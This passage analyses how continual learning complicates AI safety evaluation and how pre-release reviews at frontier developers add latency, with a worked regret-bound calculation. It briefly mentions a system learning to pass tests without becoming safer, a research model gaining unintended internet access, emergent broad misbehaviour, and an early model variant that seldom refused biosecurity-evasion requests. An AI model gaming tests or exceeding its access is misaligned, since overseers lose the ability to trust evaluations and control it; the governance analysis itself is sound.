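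Small changes in training can also have effects far from their target. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, cites a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" style of conversation. In a more serious case, training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour led to broader misbehaviour. Retesting only the behaviour that an update was meant to change would miss such effects.

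Pacchiardi and colleagues say developers should ideally test a system after each adaptation, but consider this infeasible when the changes are frequent and differ between users. If a million users each had a copy that changed daily, the developer would have a million new systems to test every day. They propose instead that developers study the paths a system's learning can take by exposing copies to many sequences of experience before release, then use the results to forecast how the behaviour of systems in use will change.

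Such forecasts may be unreliable because the system's outputs influence what it learns from next. Freezing the parameters doesn't remove the problem, because a system's behaviour can still change between retrainings as it learns within a conversation or through stored notes, both of which Pacchiardi and colleagues also count as learning. With yearly retraining, a test therefore stays valid for the year only if this learning doesn't change the system's behaviour much.

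The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state, with a new evaluation whenever it goes further. This would allow many small updates between full tests, much like the plans for pre-approved changes in medical devices. It is hard to measure the distance in a way that reflects danger, since a small change in the parameters can alter behaviour a great deal. Constant testing also carries a risk, because a system that learns from the tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

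### How reviews lengthen the latency

Developers of the most capable models currently test each version before release, which adds to k. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

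Some of the waiting comes even earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Incidents can also add delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

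Outside testing of a model before release can take weeks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model could help people misuse biology. SecureBio received access on 26 October and updated versions on 6 November, and it delivered its final report on 13 November. The public release came on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access. Nothing that users of the previous model did in those 22 days could have influenced the version SecureBio first received.

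The time between releases was longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 75 days later, with new assessments of the model's biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities. Smaller updates also need tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), about an October update to two other models, covers topics including attempts to bypass safeguards, false statements and deception of users.

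Suppose a developer releases a version every 75 days, trains each one on data from the use of earlier versions, and needs 22 days for review. The latency is about 97 days. Over ten years, the worst-case shortfall is about 16% of the maximum, regardless of how much traffic the system gets. Without the review, it would still be about 14%, so most of the shortfall comes from the time between releases.

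If the developer instead released a version every day, with each still spending 22 days in review, the latency would be 23 days and the shortfall about 8%. Without review, the shortfall would be 1.7%. A long review therefore matters most to a developer that could otherwise update quickly. Faster tests reduce the conflict between review and frequent updates, and Cursor tests each version of its coding model even when it releases one every five hours.

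A review can also lower ρ, the worst cost of a single decision, by finding behaviour that would make a decision very costly. Since the bound is ρ√(kT), halving ρ compensates for a latency four times as long. Adding a 22-day review to daily updates multiplies k by 23, so the review lowers the bound if it reduces ρ by a factor of at least 4.8.

SecureBio's review found a problem of this kind in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening when its separate protective filters were turned off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so users might never have encountered the flaw. But if the filters had failed, a single answer could have contributed to serious harm, and retraining the model the next day would not have taken that answer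 back.
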